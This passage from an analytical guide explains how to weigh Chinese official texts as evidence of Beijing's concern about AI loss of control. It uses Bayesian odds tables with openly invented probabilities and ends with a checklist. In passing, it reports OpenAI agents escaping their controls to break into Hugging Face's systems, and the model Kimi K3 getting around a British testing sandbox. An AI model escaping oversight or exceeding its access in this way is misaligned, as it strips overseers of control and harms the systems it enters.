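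*CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which Ang co-authored, added two categories, one for orders that put officials under pressure and one for orders that tell them to be flexible. The team collected 337,038 laws, regulations and ministerial rules from 1949 to March 2023 and split them into about 3.3 million paragraphs. Three trained experts labelled 6,000 of these. In their last round of training, the experts' agreement reached 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then trained a language model on the experts' labels. The model matched them 91 percent of the time when separating instructions to act, prohibitions and paragraphs with no instruction, and 87.5 percent when sorting the instructions to act into four types. Most of its mistakes in the second task were between "flexible" and "ambiguous", which people also find hard to tell apart.

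In both digital transformation and science and technology innovation, 91% of orders were "flexible". Water policy had far fewer, because its officials work to fixed targets and technical standards. Loose wording is therefore normal when Beijing deals with new technology, and the vagueness of the 2024 clause is not a sign that its drafters were indifferent to AI safety.

The study can't show whether the clause will lead to anything, because Sun and colleagues measured how the centre gives orders, not whether anyone obeyed them. Their coders gave a mixed paragraph the label that fitted the largest share of its sentences, so half a sentence on AI would usually not affect the label. They also coded for clear intent, not detail, and by that standard the 2024 clause might count as a clear order.

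A vague line is also too easy to confirm. If it could refer to censorship, accidents or models escaping human control, almost any later rule on AI will seem to show that it mattered. Harris (*China's Third Plenum*, 2024) thinks such documents are vague because they reflect a consensus among conflicting groups. He adds that outsiders know little about how the Party implements its plenum resolutions, or whether it implements all of them.

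### PLA Daily before Zhang Youxia's fall

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and the army's top operational commander. Two weeks later Arran Hope (2026), editor of the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reviewed past issues of the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and argued that its daily readers were probably less surprised than everyone else.

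Hope begins with an article of 11 November 2025, which announced that the army's fight against corruption had entered a "new critical juncture". It was the first of at least 26 articles published over more than six weeks. One of the last warned of corrupting influences hidden within friendships and families, and the final one was about leading officials who abuse public power for private gain. On 12 January the paper told the story of Zhao Zhili, a decorated soldier of the Korean War whom the authorities found guilty of corruption decades later, and the writer remarked that nobody could have imagined it. The announcement about Zhang came 12 days after this story, not exactly a week after it as Hope says.

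A careful reader in December could have predicted that more senior officers would fall, but that prediction did not require reading *PLA Daily*. Purges had been going on since 2023, and another vice chairman, He Weidong, had lost his post in October 2025. The newspaper did suggest that He's fall had not ended the campaign, which would have been useful to anyone expecting a pause.

It did not give a name or a date. The story of Zhao would fit any old soldier with a good war record, and Hope concedes that the possible reference to Zhang in the article about friendships is "far from obvious". Even the length of the series is uncertain evidence. Hope found no other series as long, but calls the search cursory and asks readers to write in if they know of one.

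Another article in the same issue makes the parallels look even weaker. K. Tristan Tang compared the *PLA Daily* editorials on the two purges and found that the one on Zhang lacked some of the harsh language about lost principles and betrayed loyalty that appeared in the one on He. Tang concluded that Zhang probably fell because of a dispute with Xi over how fast to train the army rather than personal corruption. If so, the articles about officials enriching themselves described the wrong offence. The Party may use anti-corruption language for all its purges, but then a series on corruption would be even weaker evidence of who will be purged next.

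Hope acknowledges that after a purge "it is easy to see confirmatory evidence in every article". A fairer test would be to give analysts several six-week runs of the newspaper, with the dates removed, and ask which runs came just before a commander was purged.

### What defenders of close reading reply

The critics' case is strongest where hindsight combines with selection, because analysts write about the ominous phrase that preceded a purge and seldom about equally ominous ones that nothing followed. The problem is getting worse because analysts have fewer other sources to check a reading against. Victor notes that Xi's military reforms abolished seven regional commands along with their newspapers, which used to carry details that the national military press leaves out. He adds that the Party now makes important decisions in a smaller circle, so fewer people could correct a mistaken reading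 even if they were willing to talk. Still, the most accurate foreign reporting on the new leadership before the 2022 Party Congress came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which suggests that good reporters can still learn things that readers of official texts would miss.

Defenders reply that seizing on one phrase is bad practice and does not test the method. Hope argues that little can replace following what the Party says every day and getting used to its wording, so that a change stands out. The Party also has reason to be clear in these newspapers, because millions of its members need to understand them.

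Some of the evidence supports comparing a phrase with past usage. The Policy Change Index compares each quarter with the previous five years, and Howard Wang's counts of the new phrase on development and security covered several years of newspapers. Both therefore had a baseline for normal usage. Foreign reporters who saw a harder line on Taiwan in one changed verb in 2024 had not looked back far enough.

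But the defence has two limits for AI. The index and Wang's counts detected broad shifts that filled newspapers for months, and no official line on loss of control has had nearly that much coverage. The record is also short. A daily reader can learn how *People's Daily* normally writes about AI risk, and would notice if an editorial repeated *Qiushi*'s sentence about human survival, but there are hardly any finished cases to show how often such a change leads to binding rules on frontier models.

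Analysts could start collecting predictions now. For example, someone who thinks the *Qiushi* sentence signals a change of policy could write down which higher-ranking document will repeat it and by what date.

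## Deciding how much weight to give a line

Anyone who writes down a prediction about a Party line first has to decide what the line is evidence for. "Beijing takes AI risk seriously" is too vague to test, because it could mean any of these claims:

1. China's leaders have noticed that AI carries risks.
2. They rank loss of control as a distinct priority, apart from censorship, hacking and industrial accidents.
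3. They would accept costs to reduce the risk of losing control, such as slower progress or lost sales.

"China's leaders" is vague too. In 2024, according to The Economist, the industry ministry wanted researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners tended to favour faster development. The national AI law dropped off that year's agenda because of such disagreements. A line that one ministry sponsored may show only what that ministry wants, but the three claims here are about Xi and the Politburo.

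### From noticing a risk to paying for it

RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that Washington may not need threats to get China to agree to limits on superintelligence. It cites, among other evidence, a Central Committee report that listed AI alongside "biohazards and natural disasters". That list is good evidence for the first claim, but the argument depends on the third.

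Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaders who had noticed AI risk would approve something like the 2024 clause 90 percent of the time, and leaders who had not noticed it would approve it 10 percent of the time. The clause is then nine times as likely if the leaders had noticed the risk, so a reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that they had should move to 90 percent.

The line raises the probability of the third claim much less. Leaders who would slow their companies down can publish such a sentence about as easily as leaders who would not, so it barely helps to tell them apart. It can make the third claim more likely only by making the second more likely. Suppose a quarter of leaderships that rank loss of control as a priority would also slow their companies down to reduce the risk. If the second claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, the third has a 5 percent chance.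 A line that raises the second to 30 percent raises the third to 7.5 percent.

Cases where safety and growth conflict are better evidence of what the government would sacrifice for safety. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that on 3 November the planning official Wang Ruomeng promised AI safety standards, but also transition periods and guidance to lighten the burden on AI companies, and "sandboxes" in which they could experiment. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu says openly that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government willing to sacrifice a lot for control might discourage that goal, though it could do so in private.

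The 2013 plenum is also a reason for caution about the third claim. David Lubin (2024) of Chatham House, a London think tank, recounts in *China's third plenum – watch what they do, not what they say* that the Party upgraded the role of markets from "basic" to "decisive", and many in the West expected a turn towards private business. Instead, growth in private output collapsed in the following years. The change of wording was real and came in a document of the highest rank, but readers could not tell from it what the leadership would give up.

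### Updating by odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A claim with a 20 percent chance of being true has an 80 percent chance of being false, so its odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

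Heuer (1999) recommends a similar procedure in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA. Analysts list the possible explanations, then ask how probable each piece of evidence would be under each one. Niemoczynski (2025) writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* that Heuer's work remains widely influential.

The table applies this to the second claim, that the leaders rank loss of control as a distinct priority. **All the probabilities in the table are invented**, including the starting figure of 20 percent.

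| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio used | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| A general AI safety clause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| An explicit line on loss of control, counted in full | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.20 | 55% |
| The same line, if it shares a source with the clause | | | 1.73 | 0.69 | 41% |
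| No binding test for frontier models | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.43 | 30% |

The fourth row replaces the third, and the last row continues from the fourth.

The general clause deserves little weight because leaders who want AI oversight for other reasons, such as concern about hacking or industrial accidents, would often approve it too. Fewer of those other concerns would lead to the explicit line, so it deserves more weight.

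### Estimating the second number

The ratio depends equally on how likely worried leaders would be to write the line and how likely unworried leaders would be to write it. The second probability is harder to estimate because the claim that leaders are worried can be false in many ways. People also usually find it easier to imagine why worried leaders would write a line than why unworried ones would.

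One method is to split "false", where the leaders do not rank loss of control as a priority, into cases. Take an explicit line in a speech to foreigners, like Xi's in July 2026. Suppose that in the "false" case the leaders are equally likely to mainly want influence abroad or to mainly fear unrest at home. They might use such a line 35 percent of the time if they mainly want influence, and 5 percent if they mainly fear unrest. The average is 20 percent, the figure in the table.

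Leaders who wanted to impress foreigners would have much less reason to include the same line in an internal order to ministries. If their chance of including it fell to 10 percent, the average would fall to 7.5 percent. If worried leaders were still 60 percent likely to include it, the ratio would rise from 3 to 8.

Events can also lower the ratio. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how a Chinese model, Kimi K3, later got around a British testing sandbox. After incidents like these, almost any government might mention loss of control. If worried leaders were then 70 percent likely to do so and unworried leaders 40 percent, the ratio would be only 1.75. The same words are therefore weaker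 evidence of worry in a speech from late 2026 than in one from 2023.

A list of possible explanations is never complete, and people tend to forget what is missing from it. Heuer describes an experiment in which mechanics estimated how often different causes keep a car from starting. One group saw a full list of causes, and another saw a list with three main branches missing. The second group should have counted all the missing causes under "other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. Someone listing explanations for a Party line should leave generous room for ones nobody has thought of.

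### Lines that would appear anyway

A line that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to help a doctor identify the illness. In a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because Saddam might promise either course and then take the other.

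A speech on AI would probably include the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" whatever the speaker feared, so its appearance is weak evidence of the speaker's concerns. An unexplained omission might be more informative.

Actions can be ambiguous in the same way. In the DigiChina forum on Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati noted reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. She could not tell whether the motive was concern about alignment or a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad. Either motive would make restrictions likely, so the restrictions alone would hardly help a reader tell which one was behind them. An order that let foreign companies use a model but forbade anyone to publish it before a safety test would be more informative.

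Vivid language also leads readers to give a line too much weight. Heuer warns that concrete and colourful information affects people more than its value as evidence justifies. Foreigners like to quote Chinese officials who have compared AI to a runaway wild horse and to Pandora's box. An instruction to set up technology monitoring is duller, but it deserves more weight because it gives officials a task.

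### When several lines are really one

In the table, the explicit line would have brought the estimate to 55 percent if it had been independent of the general clause. But both come from the same leadership and may draw on the same advisers or earlier documents. Once a Decision has mentioned AI safety, speechwriters also have a reason to mention it again, regardless of what the leaders now fear.

The table allows for this by using the square root of 3, about 1.73, in place of 3. This is a rule of thumb for lines that overlap by about half. A second line that only copied the first would count as 1, and an independent one would count as 3. A more careful analyst would estimate how likely the second line was, given the first. Raising the probability that the explicit line would appear if the claim were false from 0.2 to 0.35 would have almost the same effect as taking the square root.

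Counting repeated lines as independent evidence can lead to large errors. Xi's call in April 2025 for monitoring, warning and emergency response reappeared in four later texts, from the AI Plus opinions to the Shanghai speech. One was the Five-Year Plan, whose wording, Concordia AI noted, "closely mirrors" his remarks. Suppose each appearance had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An analyst who started at 20 percent and treated all five appearances as independent would reach 65 percent, while one who treated them as one piece of evidence would reach 27 percent.

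*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that studies catastrophic AI risk, lists twelve entries as signs of a "desire to coordinate" on AI. Most are statements by Chinese officials and experts. One scientist, Zeng Yi, appears in four entries, and three other entries contain some version of the call for a widely accepted governance framework, which goes back to the 2023 initiative. The list is reasonable evidence that Chinese diplomats want to talk about AI, but this repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

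The most distinctive entry is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It at least rules out a particular action, though possibly one that neither side wanted to take.

Foreign commentaries may not be independent of one another either. RealClearWire pairs biohazards with natural disasters, as does The Economist's account of the plenum, which left out cybersecurity. The two publications may have chosen the same items independently, but a reader who finds the pairing in several articles should check whether they all relied on one reading of the Decision.

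### Counting what is missing

The last row of the table lowers the estimate because China has no test that frontier models must pass. Heuer advises analysts to ask, before writing "there is no evidence", whether they could realistically expect to see any. In 1998 American intelligence reported no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but this was a poor reason to rule out a test because India might have been hiding its preparations.

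A general testing rule would be hard to hide, because developers would have to know about it. But Beijing could give secret orders to a few companies, and worried leaders might be slow to act. In the table, therefore, leaders who rank loss of control as a priority have a 50 percent chance of having no such rule yet. Other leaders have an 80 percent chance, because they might still require tests for another reason, such as hacking.

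Company disclosures are weaker evidence. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had them at or before launch. Companies may have tested other models privately. The figures show that publishing safety results is not normal practice in China, but they show very little about what the Politburo wants.

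China also has partial measures. AsiaOne reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued AI agent guidelines that ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines mention "operational loss of control". Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. None of these measures is a compulsory test that a frontier model could fail, but they are a reason not to treat the missing rule as decisive.

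An analyst should decide in advance what would count as such a test. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have started to build a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. If passing it became compulsory, some observers would probably say that Beijing had acted on frontier risk. The analyst's estimate should change a great deal if the benchmark tests whether a model resists shutdown, but not much if it tests for data leaks.

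### What drives the answer

The final figure of 30 percent looks more precise than it is. The next table changes one invented input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input changed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability: 10% or 40% instead of 20% | 16% | 54% |
| Probability of the explicit line if the claim is false: 0.4 or 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 23% | 38% |
| Weight of the explicit line: none or full instead of the square root | 20% | 43% |
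| Probability of no binding test if the claim is true: 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 21% | 38% |

The starting probability matters most. Two analysts could agree on every translation and every ratio and still end up at 16 and 54 percent because they began with different views of Xi. They would do better to compare their reasons for those views, such as how often leaders' words have led to action that required sacrifice, because arguing about another phrase would not settle their disagreement.

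In this example, the factors for the general clause and the missing test cancel out, since 1.6 times 0.625 is 1. The whole rise from 20 to 30 percent comes from the explicit line, so that line deserves the most checking.

Changing the probabilities assigned to the evidence about the missing test moves the final estimate only slightly. The example in the section on follow-through used 0.65 and 0.9 as the chances of seeing no binding rule by the end of 2026. With those figures the final estimate would be 33 percent instead of 30.

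### How much confidence a decision needs

Whether 30 percent is high or low depends on what someone plans to do with it. If acting on a claim brings a gain when the claim is true and a loss when it is false, acting makes sense once the probability is above this threshold:

threshold = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

Washington risks fairly little by talking with Beijing about loss of control. If the talks fail, it has wasted some time and perhaps given China good publicity. Suppose that loss is 1 and the possible gain is 9. Talks are then worthwhile if the second claim has more than a 10 percent chance of being true, and the estimate is 30 percent. Even if the claim is false, the talks may be useful, since neither government wants a misunderstanding over an AI accident. After Xi and Trump agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September, Ifeng reported that the next round would take place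 in November.

Relying on Chinese restraint is a very different decision. If American companies slowed down, wrongly assuming Chinese companies would do the same, the United States could lose its lead. With a loss of 9 and a gain of 3, the threshold is 75 percent. This decision also depends on the third claim, which had a probability of only 7.5 percent in the earlier example, and no plausible reading of one Party line could raise that to 75 percent.

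Verification would lower the threshold. RealClearWire suggests that governments could find large AI data centres by their power consumption. If monitoring caught cheating early and cut the loss to 1, the threshold would fall to 25 percent, still well above 7.5 percent. Negotiators could learn more by proposing a specific inspection or limit, because Beijing's answer to a proposal that required concessions would be better evidence about the third claim than another speech.

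The same caution applies to people who want to race. A low estimate for the third claim does not prove that China would refuse every deal, and how much its leaders would give up may depend on what they are offered. If an uncontrolled race could be catastrophic, even a small chance of agreement may justify making an offer.

### Two sentences rewritten

The Economist wrote that at the 2024 plenum Xi had sent his "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". A sentence that stayed within the evidence might read:

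In July 2024 the Central Committee called for an AI safety oversight system and listed it with cybersecurity, biosafety and disaster relief. This suggests the leadership saw AI as a public safety problem. But the text does not mention loss of control, so it is weak evidence that Xi feared that outcome.

The new version attributes the clause to the body that adopted it, restores the neighbouring text that was left out, and supports the first claim without making the second. Sheehan struck a similar balance that August in an article whose summary said that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained "tied up in geopolitical competition and technological advancement".

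The forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* goes wrong in the opposite direction. Its author was answering people who thought that a Chinese AI guideline meant Beijing might join a disarmament treaty, and dismissed the guideline as "a PR statement". The author was right that a guideline is poor evidence for the third claim, but that does not make it worthless for the first. Someone who said the same of the 2024 clause could write instead:

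The 2024 clause mentions no danger, ministry or penalty, so it is almost no evidence of whether Beijing would slow AI development. It does show that the leadership put AI oversight on a list of tasks for officials to complete by 2029.

This version keeps the author's doubt about costs but drops the idea that the line was only for show, since a clause addressed mainly to Chinese officials is an odd choice for foreign publicity.

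### Checklist

1. **Find the original.** Get the Chinese text, its date and the full paragraph. Do not rely on a quotation in a news story.
2. **Rank the source.** Write down who approved the text and whether it speaks for the leadership, a ministry, a journal or one author.
3. **Identify the danger.** Look at the object of the sentence, the examples nearby, the remedy and the agency that has to act.
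4. **Look for older wording.** Compare the line with several earlier texts, including those between two similar meetings.
5. **Choose one claim.** Decide whether the line is supposed to show that leaders noticed a risk, ranked loss of control as a priority or would accept costs.
6. **Write down a starting probability** before weighing the line, with a reason for it.
7. **Estimate two numbers.** How likely is this line if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false? If the answers are the same, stop here.
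8. **Check for copies.** Count lines from the same source as one piece of evidence, or give the later ones less weight.
9. **Check what followed.** Count a missing measure only if worried leaders would probably have taken it by now and outsiders would have seen it.
10. **Change the inputs one at a time.** Report the range of results and say which input matters most.
11. **Name the decision.** Work out how much confidence it needs and which of the three claims it depends on.
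12. **Set a test for later.** Write down what would raise or lower the estimate, and a date for checking.
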